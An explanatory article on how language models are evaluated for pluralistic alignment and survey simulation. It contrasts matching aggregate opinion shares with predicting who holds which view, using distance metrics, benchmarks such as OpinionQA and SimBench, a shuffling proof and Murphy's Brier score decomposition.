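# Matching the distribution of opinions versus capturing who believes what in pluralistic alignment

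## The share who hold a view and the people who hold it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment is a branch of it that starts from the fact that people disagree about those values. Developers usually align a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, by collecting human ratings of its answers and training it to give answers that people rate highly. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *Position* that this fits the model to an average preference and treats the variation between people as noise.

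Sorensen and colleagues describe three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinion that a public finds acceptable. A steerable model answers faithfully from whatever perspective someone asks it to take. A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give each answer to a prompt as a chosen population is. If 30% of Japanese adults say yes to a question, a model meant to match them should say yes with probability 0.3. Ordinary alignment training seems to make models worse at this kind of matching. Sorensen and colleagues tested Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, and found that the aligned version was further from the answers of US respondents than the unaligned version. The distances were 0.53 and 0.37, on a measure that is zero when the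 shares giving each answer are identical.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works, write distributional pluralism as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where x is the question, y an answer, g the people who serve as the reference, and M and H stand for the model and the humans. A great deal hangs on g. Let g be all the adults of a country, and the condition concerns national totals only. A model can then meet it with no information at all about which adults said what. Let g run through regions, parties or age groups, and the single condition becomes many, each with fewer survey respondents behind it. The definition itself does not settle the choice. Sorensen and colleagues count the need to pick a population among its limitations, along with the awkward fact that a faithful model will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold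 it.

How much g matters depends on what the model is for. People regularly ask chatbots contested questions, and Sorensen and colleagues note that current models often give confident but inconsistent advice that affects what users go on to think. For chatbots, getting the range or the proportions of opinion right would already be an improvement.

Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, describe the growing use of "silicon samples", sets of model answers that replace or supplement those of real respondents. They gave three models six facts about each of 340 people in the 2022 General Social Survey, a large US survey, and had the models predict each person's answers to two questions about vaccines. They argue that agreement with individuals and fit to the overall distribution are separate targets that need separate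 validation. Neither is easy to achieve. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports for the Pew Research Center that synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

Models can also stand in for raters. Sorensen and colleagues propose benchmarks built around a "jury" of people. A developer could, for example, train a separate model to predict how each juror would score an answer. An online community could fill the jury with the users who suffer most from harassment and moderate posts by their standards. The developer would then need to know how those particular users would rate a post, and the overall share of users who find it offensive would be almost useless.

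### What the overall share leaves out

In a hypothetical survey of 50 urban and 50 rural residents, 80% of the urban residents and 20% of the rural residents support a policy.

| | Support | Oppose | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rural | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 100 |

An *item* is a survey question, like the one here, or a text that people rate. The bottom row gives the *marginal distribution*, which is the share of the whole population giving each answer. Here it is 50% for and 50% against. A *conditional distribution* is the share giving each answer among people with a stated attribute or history. For urban residents, it is 80% for and 20% against. The condition can also be age, party or a person's earlier answers.

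The four inner cells, each divided by 100, make up the *joint distribution*, which gives the share of people with each combination of attribute and answer. The rest of the table can be calculated from it. Adding up a column gives a marginal share, and dividing a row by its total gives a conditional distribution. But someone who sees only the totals (50 urban, 50 rural, 50 for and 50 against) cannot fill in the inner cells.

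Joint distributions also cover combinations of answers. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, describe two yes-or-no variables that are each "yes" half the time. The two may match in every person or be unrelated, and the totals for each variable are the same either way.

Researchers get a conditional forecast from a model by putting a *persona*, a description of a person, in the prompt before the question. In *Survey Response Generation*, for instance, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tell the model that it is a political scientist predicting responses, then give it the attributes of one real survey respondent and the question. Averaging the forecasts for all urban respondents gives a forecast for urban residents, and averaging the forecasts for all respondents gives a forecast of the marginal distribution.

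### Reading a distribution from a model

A person in a survey gives one answer, but a model can yield a whole distribution of answers. The three common ways to measure that distribution give different results.

The oldest uses *token probabilities*. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Given a question with lettered options, those probabilities already contain a distribution over the answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which set the pattern for much later work, takes the probabilities of the option letters and rescales them to add up to one:

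share of A = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B) + …).

If "A" has probability 0.6 and "B" 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 spread over tokens that are not answers, the shares are 75% and 25%. This takes only one query, but companies do not always reveal these probabilities. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) uses the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is all that OpenAI's interface returned, and repeated sampling for GPT-5.

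*Repeated sampling* means asking the same question many times and counting the answers. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) divides the number of replies that choose an option by the number of valid replies, which excludes refusals and muddled answers. For a one-letter answer, with the model's randomness setting (its temperature) at 1, the counts converge on the token probabilities. Repeated sampling therefore has the same weakness as reading those probabilities directly, because many models put nearly all their probability on one answer. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), asking for a single travel destination produced a degenerate distribution, with practically no spread, at both low and normal temperature, while asking for a full distribution produced 34 or 35 destinations.

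That request is an example of *stated percentages*, where the prompt asks the model to write a percentage for each option. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested the methods on a biased coin. They told the model the coin's probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from those given in the prompt. Stated percentages were much closer, and so was a string of 30 flips written in one reply.

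The three methods ranked in the same order on questions about political opinions, national values and taste in books. On a distance measure from 0 to 1, GPT-4's stated percentages missed the human shares by 0.229 on average, its strings of 30 answers by 0.278 and its token probabilities by 0.550. Token probabilities, the standard method, made GPT-4 look worse than giving every option an equal share, which would have missed by 0.363.

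Newer models show much the same gap. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on a set of behavioural science tests. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when they stated it directly than when the researchers pooled their individual answers. Models with extra training on behavioural data tended to show the opposite pattern. Centaur-70B, which was trained on psychology experiments, ranked second on pooled answers and last on stated distributions.

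Stated percentages are probably the right choice for forecasting a survey. But *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found that the most likely answer according to a model's stated percentages differed from the most likely answer according to its token probabilities on 37% of World Values Survey questions, averaged over three open models that had to predict the opinions of particular groups. A model's percentages can therefore describe the public well without matching the answers it gives. Chatbot users see those answers, and an evaluation that looks only at stated percentages doesn't measure them.

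The method used to get answers from a model can also favour either matching the distribution of opinions or predicting who holds them. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight such methods across 32 million simulated answers to political surveys. Having the model state percentages gave the best match to the distribution of answers within groups, while forcing it to pick a single valid option generally did best at predicting individuals. Two studies of the same model can therefore reach different conclusions about it even if they use the same metrics, so readers need to know the method to interpret a result.

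### Four models with the same total

Suppose four models each forecast the same 100 people's support for the policy, once with an urban persona and once with a rural one. All four use the same method, so method can't explain any differences between their forecasts.

| Model | Forecast for urban residents | Forecast for rural residents | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |
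| Correct | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Reversed | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Exaggerating | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Each group is half the population, so the overall forecast is half the urban forecast plus half the rural one. That is 40% + 10% for the correct model, 10% + 40% for the reversed model, 50% + 0% for the exaggerating model, and 25% + 25% for the average model, so all four give 50%. Any other two forecasts that add up to 100%, such as 63% and 37%, give the same total. The marginal distribution therefore fixes only the sum of the two forecasts. The difference between them can range from complete support in the city and none in the countryside to the exact opposite.

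The average model's answers do not vary with the persona. The correct model reproduces both conditional distributions but cannot identify which ten urban residents oppose the policy. The reversed model's answers vary strongly with the persona, but in the wrong direction. The exaggerating model's answers vary in the right direction, but it predicts unanimity where there is only a majority.

These cases are all arithmetic, but some are closer to real behaviour than others. Hou and Wang use a version of the average model in which true support is 30% and 70% in two equal groups and the forecast is 50% for both. The forecast gets the total exactly right but misses the 40-point difference between the groups. Wu and Bodhwani use the reversed case, with the same 80% and 20%, and say that it shows a mathematical possibility and is not a finding about any model. The exaggerating model has more empirical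 support. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

Any of the four models would be adequate for a headline figure on public support. A campaign looking for supporters to mobilise would go to the wrong half of the population if it used the reversed model, and would learn nothing about where to find them from the average one. If it used the exaggerating model, it would overlook the ten rural residents who already agree with it.

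Researchers have checked aggregate results far more often than individual ones. Hou and Wang reviewed 27 reports that compare model output with human data. Marginal distributions were examined in 23 and differences between groups in 19, but only six looked at individual responses and five at joint structure (a report can count more than once). A model's rank can differ between aggregate and individual measures. In BehaviorBench, Centaur-70B ranked second of 20 models at matching distributions and eighteenth at predicting individuals, while Claude Opus 4.6 ranked ninth and third.

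A comparison of overall shares gives the average, correct, reversed and exaggerating models the same perfect result. Which evaluations can tell them apart?

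## Comparing answer shares question by question

Researchers usually compare a model with a population one survey question at a time. They measure the distance between the model's answer shares and the human ones on each question, then average over all the questions. The usual measures are total variation distance, Jensen–Shannon distance and Wasserstein distance, and how bad a forecast looks can depend on which one is used.

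### Three distances on one question

The Pew Research Center asked Americans what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending for education. The table shows their answers next to two invented forecasts. The answers are from Jo (2026), *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, rounded here to whole percentages.

| | Respondents | Near miss | Far miss |
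|---|---|---|---|
| A top priority | 54% | 34% | 34% |
| Important, but not a top priority | 34% | 54% | 34% |
| A lower priority | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Should not be done | 4% | 4% | 24% |
| *Total variation distance* | | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| *Jensen–Shannon distance* | | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| *Wasserstein distance, scaled to 0–1* | | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Both forecasts put the share answering "a top priority" 20 points too low. The near miss adds those points to the next answer down, and the far miss adds them to the answer at the opposite end of the scale.

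*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the gaps between the human shares p and the model's shares q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|.

Each forecast has two gaps of 0.20, so each scores ½ × 0.40 = 0.20. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes this score as the fraction of responses that must switch options for the forecast to match the survey. The score does not depend on how far apart those options are.

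*Jensen–Shannon distance* compares each distribution with M, the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), where KL(P‖M) = Σ p_k log₂(p_k / m_k).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an older measure of how far one distribution is from another. Its value can change if you swap the two distributions, and it is infinite if a model gives zero probability to an answer somebody chose. The Jensen–Shannon distance is symmetric and stays between 0 and 1, which is why *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020) uses it as the main measure. For the near miss, M is 44%, 44%, 8% and 4%, both KL terms are 0.033, and the distance is √0.033 = 0.18. For the far miss, the terms are 0.087 and 0.060, which gives a distance of 0.27. The far miss has the larger distance because it adds 20 points to an answer only 4% of people gave, and this measure is sensitive to large relative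 errors on rare answers. The order of the answers still doesn't affect the distance.

*Wasserstein distance* is the least movement that turns one distribution into the other, when moving the whole population by one answer costs 1. For K answers in order, it equals

W(P, Q) = |F_P(1) − F_Q(1)| + … + |F_P(K−1) − F_Q(K−1)|,

where F(k) is the share giving answer k or an earlier one. The near miss needs 0.20 of the population to move one step, so W = 0.20. The far miss needs the same people to move three steps, so W = 0.60. Dividing by the longest possible move, K − 1 = 3, gives 0.07 and 0.20.

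Wasserstein distance is the natural choice for ordered answers because it accounts for how far apart they are. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* gives an extreme example in which every person answers "A great deal". A model that always answers "A fair amount" and a model that always answers "Not at all" have the same total variation distance from the public, although "A fair amount" is clearly closer. Wasserstein distance requires an assumption about the spacing between answers. The paper numbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on, which treats every step as equally large, and it needs special rules for refusals and for answers like "Neither".

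When the answers have no order, as with a list of parties, total variation or Jensen–Shannon distance makes more sense than Wasserstein distance, which would depend on the order in which the answers were listed. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) uses total variation for categories and Wasserstein distance for numbers, and it scores errors about individuals separately.

### From OpinionQA to SimBench

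*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls, with answers from the US public and 60 demographic groups. Its alignment score is 1 − W/(K − 1), averaged over questions, where W is the Wasserstein distance between two answer distributions and K is the number of answer options. A score of 1 is a perfect match. On most topics, the nine models tested agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. One of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Comparing answer shares is good at catching failures like this, and the paper offers the dataset as a probe for them but warns against using it as "a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized".

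*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, and its similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answer shares and a country's. The Anthropic model tested was closest to the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of respondents in the United States and 83% in Russia chose it. Durmus and colleagues concede in a footnote that averaging the answers within a country leaves out the variation between its people.

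Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets, from opinion polls to moral dilemmas and gambles, and tested 45 models on them. Raw distances are hard to compare across such different questions, so they measure how far a model improves on U, a forecast that gives every answer an equal share:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)).

A perfect forecast scores 100, an equal split scores 0, and a forecast worse than an equal split scores below 0. On the education question, the equal split (25% for each answer) has a total variation distance of 0.38, so the near miss and the far miss both score 100 × (1 − 0.20/0.38), or about 47. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average of TV(P, U) over the whole dataset, because dividing by each question's own value would mean dividing by zero whenever people split evenly.

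The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.80. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero. Later models may do better, although the evidence comes from a much narrower test. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 Pew questions about the economy and found an average total variation distance of 0.142 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.271 for an equal split. Those distances would give Claude Opus 4.6 a score of about 48.

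Hu and colleagues also measured how much people disagreed on each question, using entropy scaled so that 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means an even split. They compared 13 base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. Where people nearly agreed, the extra training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew (r = −0.942) and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. The base models did better on the most divided questions.

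This result is troubling for pluralistic alignment, where divided questions matter most. But it may be partly arithmetic, since an equal split is almost a perfect forecast on an evenly divided question. A model that gives every answer a similar share will do well there even if it has no information about the topic. The comparison also mixes the effect of training with the effect of the measurement method, because Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from the base models but asked the trained models for percentages.

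Grief-Albert and colleagues compared base and trained versions in three pairs of models, giving both versions in a pair the same task. When the models had to answer as individual respondents, the base versions came closer to the human shares in every pair, with distances of 0.25 to 0.27, compared with 0.37 to 0.46 for the trained versions. When the models had to state percentages, the trained versions came closer in two of the three pairs. The loss of variety therefore shows up mainly when a model answers as one person at a time.

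### Shuffling the answers leaves the score unchanged

None of these scores depends on which person receives which forecast, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a model makes a forecast for each of n people, and let q_i(k) be the probability it gives to answer k for person i. If the model picks a single answer, q_i(k) is 1 for that answer and 0 for the rest. The model's overall share for answer k is the average over people, just as *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) writes a population's answers as an average over respondent profiles:

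Q(k) = (1/n) Σ_i q_i(k).

Now shuffle the forecasts, so that person i receives the one made for person σ(i), where σ is any reordering of the n people. The new overall share is

Q′(k) = (1/n) Σ_i q_σ(i)(k) = (1/n) Σ_i q_i(k) = Q(k),

because both sums contain the same n terms in a different order. The human shares P haven't changed either. Total variation, Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein distance are all calculated from P and Q alone, and the SimBench score adds only the equal split U. Every one of them therefore stays exactly the same. ∎

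In the survey of urban and rural residents, swapping the two groups' forecasts turns the correct model into the reversed one without changing the score. Adding questions doesn't fix this. Even if the forecasts were shuffled differently for each of a thousand questions, leaving every simulated person with a random mix of other people's opinions, the average score would stay the same.

The proof assumes that all respondents have equal weight. If a survey weights respondents differently, the result still holds for swaps between people with the same weight. Swapping forecasts between members of a group and non-members can change the group's score, but swapping them among members cannot.

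### A simulated panel against one direct question

The proof leaves open whether real models reach the right totals by simulating people well or in some other way. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, tested this by giving the same models two tasks. In the first, a model played up to 500 survey respondents, each described by four attributes such as gender, age band, region and education, and ticked all the options that applied to each respondent. In the second, Doudkin asked the model directly what percentage of the population would choose each option, and averaged up to 20 replies.

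The main analysis covers two sets of questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey, and one from the Eurobarometer survey in Germany. People could tick several options, so the shares don't add up to 100% and total variation doesn't apply. Doudkin instead averaged the gap between the model's share and the published share across all options. The table gives that error in percentage points, with the simulated panel first and the direct question second.

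| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media use, US | 16.8 / 8.9 | 11.5 / 10.9 | 8.7 / 4.9 |
| Life events, US | 8.8 / 3.2 | 11.2 / 4.9 | 11.8 / 4.3 |
| Most important issues, Germany | 16.3 / 8.4 | 15.0 / 5.8 | 11.4 / 5.0 |

The direct question was more accurate in all nine pairs, with an average error of 6.27 points against 12.39 for the panels. Asking it only once gave an error of 6.45 points, almost as good as asking it 20 times. These models are fairly small, but the gap was no smaller for two stronger models that Doudkin ran on the life-events questions. Claude Sonnet 5's panel was off by 9.0 points and its direct estimate by 2.6, while GPT-5.6 Terra's panel was off by 9.5 and its direct estimate by 2.1.

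The panels did poorly partly because many options attracted no simulated respondents. This happened in 66 of the 128 combinations of option and model. About 22% of real respondents had visited an emergency room, but with two of the five models nobody on the panel had. In Germany, 23% of people named immigration as a leading issue, but with two of three models no simulated German did. Removing Doudkin's instruction to answer as would be "typical and plausible" for the person described did not change the number of unchosen options in a test with Claude Haiku 4.5. Nobody on the panel reported eight of the 13 life events, with or without the instruction.

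An average error can hide such gaps. If 3% of people have had a child in the past year and no simulated person has, the error on that option is only three points.

The panels did much better when each simulated respondent gave a probability for every option instead of ticking boxes. No option in the national surveys then had a share of zero, though this is almost guaranteed when any small positive probability counts. The German question allowed at most two choices, but two models gave probabilities that added up to more than 600%, which exceeded this limit. After Doudkin scaled them down to the permitted total, the average error over the nine pairs fell to 5.34 points, and the panels had a lower error than the direct question in four pairs.

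So asking directly is not always the most accurate method. But the same models came within a point of the 5.34 without simulating anyone, so that figure alone doesn't show that the personas were good stand-ins for Americans and Germans. Doudkin also shuffled the panels' probabilities among the personas, one option at a time, to test whether they contained much information about which choices go together. The shuffled versions reproduced real combinations about as well as the originals on life events and slightly better on media use.

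#### Groups with no published results

The models' training data may have included the national results. When Doudkin prompted two of the models to recall the published figures, their errors fell by 0.5 and 1.6 points, which suggests that they retained some information from the tables but could not reproduce them. Doudkin therefore used the raw survey data to calculate life-event shares for three narrow groups that had no published table, such as men aged 18 to 29 in the South with no more than a high school education.

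Neither approach beat simply repeating the national figures and ignoring the group, which missed by 7.00 points on average. Asking directly about the group missed by 7.47 points, and the better of the two panel methods missed by 7.65. A test against national results can't reveal this failure, because there the national figures are the right answer.

The test was small, with two models and three groups that Doudkin picked because they differed from the country as a whole. A follow-up with 30 groups was more encouraging. The models predicted fairly well which groups would have a higher share for a given option, but the predicted shares were too high or too low overall. Correcting them with real data from a few groups brought the error below that of the national table. Doudkin devised this correction after seeing the first results, so it needs a fresh test.

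Imam's results also suggest that newer models do better than repeating the national figures. Imam gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 a country's overall result and asked them to estimate how particular groups within it had answered. On 2,145 group results from recent surveys, the Claude models' estimates had a total variation distance of 0.037 to 0.039 from the actual answers, compared with 0.051 for repeating the national result. But most of the questions had appeared in earlier surveys, and assuming that each group still differed from the country as it had last time gave 0.041. Imam founded the company behind a rival model, which did worse than Claude on this test.

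#### How far the result reaches

Doudkin works for Minds AI Labs and declares a commercial interest in simulated panels. The study tests none of the company's products, and its conclusion challenges the usual way of validating such panels, so the interest is not an obvious reason to doubt it. Its narrow scope is a bigger limitation, since the personas had only four attributes and no history, and panels built on long interviews might behave differently. Doudkin left three further sets of questions out of the main analysis, mostly because the simulated and real populations did not match, although the direct question also did better in every comparison on those sets. The German wording was an unofficial translation. Repeating one run shifted the errors by about a point, so small differences between the averages mean little, but the gap between 12.39 and 6.27 is much larger than that.

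A single method that matches published shares without simulating anyone is enough to show that matching them is not evidence that a model's simulated respondents resemble real people. The proof supports the same point, since scrambling a panel that did resemble real people would not change its score. Only a bad score is informative about individuals. If every person's forecast were correct, the average would be correct too, apart from sampling error, so a large error in the total means that at least some individual forecasts are wrong.

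### When the shares are enough

Some uses need only the totals. Jo's example is a Californian who wants to know how the state will vote on a ballot measure. The result depends on how many people vote yes, so a forecast that gets the number right is useful even if it is wrong about which people vote that way. Jo also mentions book reviews. Models tend to write overwhelmingly positive ones, and a developer who wants them to be as mixed as real readers' reviews doesn't need to know which reader disliked which book.

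Predicting the totals is not trivial either. If no survey has asked a question, the model has no table to repeat and has to work out the answer from what it knows about the population and about similar questions. Jo tested whether a model can learn to do this by training a very small one, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, on the human answer shares for 70% of the OpinionQA questions. Its average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 before training. Afterwards it was 0.12 on the questions it had trained on and 0.13 on questions it had never seen.

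Much of the original error came from overconfidence, which a higher temperature can reduce without teaching the model anything about opinion. Using the best single temperature for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing the human answers in advance. Since the trained model came close to 0.11 on unseen questions, it had probably learned more about how people answer than how much they tend to disagree.

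When Jo trained the model on one topic and tested it on another, the match also improved for almost every pair of topics. Some of the largest gains came from training on COVID or politics and testing on trust in institutions. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports the same kind of transfer in larger models, up to 70 billion parameters, where fine-tuning lowered Wasserstein distances even on topics missing from the training data.

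Open-ended questions were harder. Jo also used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people things like what they read besides books (49 said magazines). After training, the average total variation distance on unseen questions was still 0.67, only 0.07 lower than before, and on about one question in five, none of the model's answers matched any that people gave. Training also made the opinion-survey model worse at a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the *Family Feud* model often stopped halfway through a joke.

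Jo's model never received a description of a person, so it learned only about the questions. That may be enough to forecast a ballot measure.

Answer shares are also much easier to obtain than individual answers. Imam trained a model on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 European countries, without using individual records. In Europe, a named person's answers about health, politics or religion fall under the strictest category of data protection law, so evaluators will often have only the totals for a question.

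## Splitting a forecast's score into calibration and resolution

If individual survey answers are available, an evaluator can score the forecast for each person against that person's answer and average the scores. Shuffling the forecasts among people now changes the result, because a forecast of 80% support scores well for someone who supports the policy and badly for someone who opposes it. With the right kind of score, the average splits exactly into parts, including one that measures how far the model's percentages are from the real frequencies and another that measures how well its forecasts separate people who answer differently.

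### Scores that reward true probabilities

If a forecast's score is the probability it gave to the answer the person chose, with higher scores being better, an overconfident model can beat the correct one. In the survey where 80% of urban residents and 20% of rural residents support a policy, the correct model, which forecasts exactly those percentages, scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. The exaggerating model, which forecasts 100% and 0%, scores 0.80. *Decomposing general scores as simple expectations* describes this rule as "rewarding punditry".

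A *proper scoring rule* avoids the problem. Let S(p, k) be the score of a forecast p when the answer turns out to be k, with lower scores being better. If the true probabilities of the answers are q, the expected score of the forecast is

s(p, q) = Σ q_k S(p, k).

The rule is proper if s(q, q) ≤ s(p, q) for every p and q, so no forecast has a better expected score than the truth. It is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by reporting dishonestly, in a 1950 paper about weather forecasts. John McCarthy stated the general condition in 1956.

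For a yes-or-no question, the *Brier score* is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of "yes" and y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

Not every penalty on the error is proper. If the true probability is 80%, a forecaster does best by saying 100% when scored on the absolute error |p − y|, and 61% when scored on its fourth power. A symmetric penalty φ on the error is proper exactly when φ′(t)/t has the same value at t and at 1 − t (Prati and Johari, 2026, *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*). The squared error meets this condition because the ratio is always 2, and some other penalties meet it too.

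The *logarithmic score* is −log p_k, where p_k is the probability that the forecast gave to the answer the person chose. Its expected value is

−Σ q_k log p_k = −Σ q_k log q_k + Σ q_k log(q_k / p_k).

The first term is the entropy of the true distribution, which doesn't depend on the forecast. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p). Since log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, Σ q_k log(p_k / q_k) is at most Σ (p_k − q_k) = 0. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when p = q, so the logarithmic score is strictly proper too. Good Judgment Open and Metaculus are both public forecasting tournaments; the first uses the Brier score and the second uses the logarithmic score.

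Waghmare and Ziegel also state the property that matters most for finding out who believes what. If the forecaster first sees a description of each person, the average of a strictly proper score is lowest only if the forecast for every description that occurs equals the true distribution of opinions among people who fit it. Comparing overall shares can't guarantee this.

### Murphy's three parts

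In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the average Brier score can be written as three terms with separate meanings. His derivation was long and partly geometric, but a few lines of algebra are enough to prove the result.

Sort people by the forecast they received. Let P_k be the k-th forecast value, w_k the share of people who received it, f_k the share of those people who said yes, and ō the share of the whole population who said yes. Everyone in a set has the same forecast, so the formula for the expected Brier score gives the average score within the set, with f_k in place of q:

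(P_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k).

Averaging over the sets gives the score for the whole population:

B = Σ w_k (P_k − f_k)² + Σ w_k f_k(1 − f_k).

The second sum can be split again. The average of the f_k is ō, so their variance is Σ w_k (f_k − ō)² = Σ w_k f_k² − ō². Therefore

Σ w_k f_k(1 − f_k) = ō − Σ w_k f_k² = ō(1 − ō) − Σ w_k (f_k − ō)².

Substituting this into the formula for B gives Murphy's result:

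B = ō(1 − ō) − Σ w_k (f_k − ō)² + Σ w_k (P_k − f_k)²

score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

*Uncertainty* depends only on the population. It is 0.25 when opinion is evenly split and 0.09 when 90% of people agree, so a Brier score of 0.16 is good on the first question and poor on the second. *Resolution* is the variance in actual support between groups of people who received different forecasts. It is subtracted, so more resolution improves the score. *Calibration error* is the average squared gap between a forecast and the actual support among the people who received it. Weather forecasters call this term "reliability", even though a higher value means the forecasts are less reliable.

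Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* obtains the same terms by comparing the Brier scores of three forecasts. The first is the model's own. The second replaces each forecast value with f_k, the observed frequency of the outcome when that value was forecast, and the third gives everyone the overall share ō. Calibration error is the first score minus the second, resolution is the third minus the second, and uncertainty is the third score.

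Siegert's version shows that resolution measures improvement over a very simple reference forecast. A better reference leaves less room for improvement. For forecasts of European summer temperatures, scored with a measure related to the Brier score, resolution fell from 0.079 to 0.043 when Siegert replaced the long-run distribution with a forecast based on the previous year's temperature. For opinion surveys, a similarly demanding reference would be each group's answers in the previous survey.

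### The four models

The table applies Murphy's split to the four models. The correct model, for example, forecasts 80% for every urban resident. The 40 who support the policy each score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the ten who oppose it each score (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, which averages 0.16. The rural residents are a mirror image, so they also average 0.16.

| Model | Urban / rural forecast | Brier score | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error |
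|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% / 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | 80% / 20% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Reversed | 20% / 80% | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Exaggerating | 100% / 0% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

All four models have the same overall share, but each has a different Brier score. The correct model has the best score, and the reversed model does much worse than the average model.

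The average model has no calibration error, because it forecasts a 50% chance of support for each of 100 people, and 50 of them support the policy. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, points out that the overall frequency of an event is always a calibrated forecast of it, although few people would call it informative. A model that is "well calibrated" on a survey may therefore have learned only the national result and be unable to tell supporters from opponents.

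The reversed model has the same resolution as the correct model because resolution depends on which people share a forecast and how they answered, not on the forecast's value. Among people given a 20% forecast, 80% supported the policy, and among those given an 80% forecast, 20% did. Both rates are 30 points from the overall share, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) describes a similar case in which a forecaster gets the sign of every prediction wrong. Resolution stays at 1, and the whole penalty appears as a calibration error of 4.

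High resolution is therefore evidence that a model's forecasts contain information about who believes what, but someone may have to reinterpret the forecasts to use it. An evaluator who reported only resolution would rank the correct, reversed and exaggerating models equally.

#### Matching the total is weaker than calibration

A calibrated model's average forecast equals the overall share, because each forecast equals the frequency in its own set and those frequencies average to ō. But a model can match the overall share and still be miscalibrated, as the reversed and exaggerating models are. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, call this weaker property "global balance". Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, call a model that has it "adjusted",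 and complain that some of the literature describes models as calibrated when they are only adjusted.

Kull and Flach also separate the part of calibration error that comes from missing the total. With the Brier score on a yes-or-no question, the average of the squared gaps P_k − f_k equals the square of their average plus their variance:

calibration error = (average forecast − ō)² + variance of the gaps.

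The first term is the square of the total variation distance between the model's overall shares and the public's. A comparison of totals can detect only this term. The reversed model's forecast is 60 points too low for urban residents and 60 points too high for rural ones. These gaps cancel in the total, so the whole 0.36 is in the second term. The exaggerating model's 20-point gaps also cancel.

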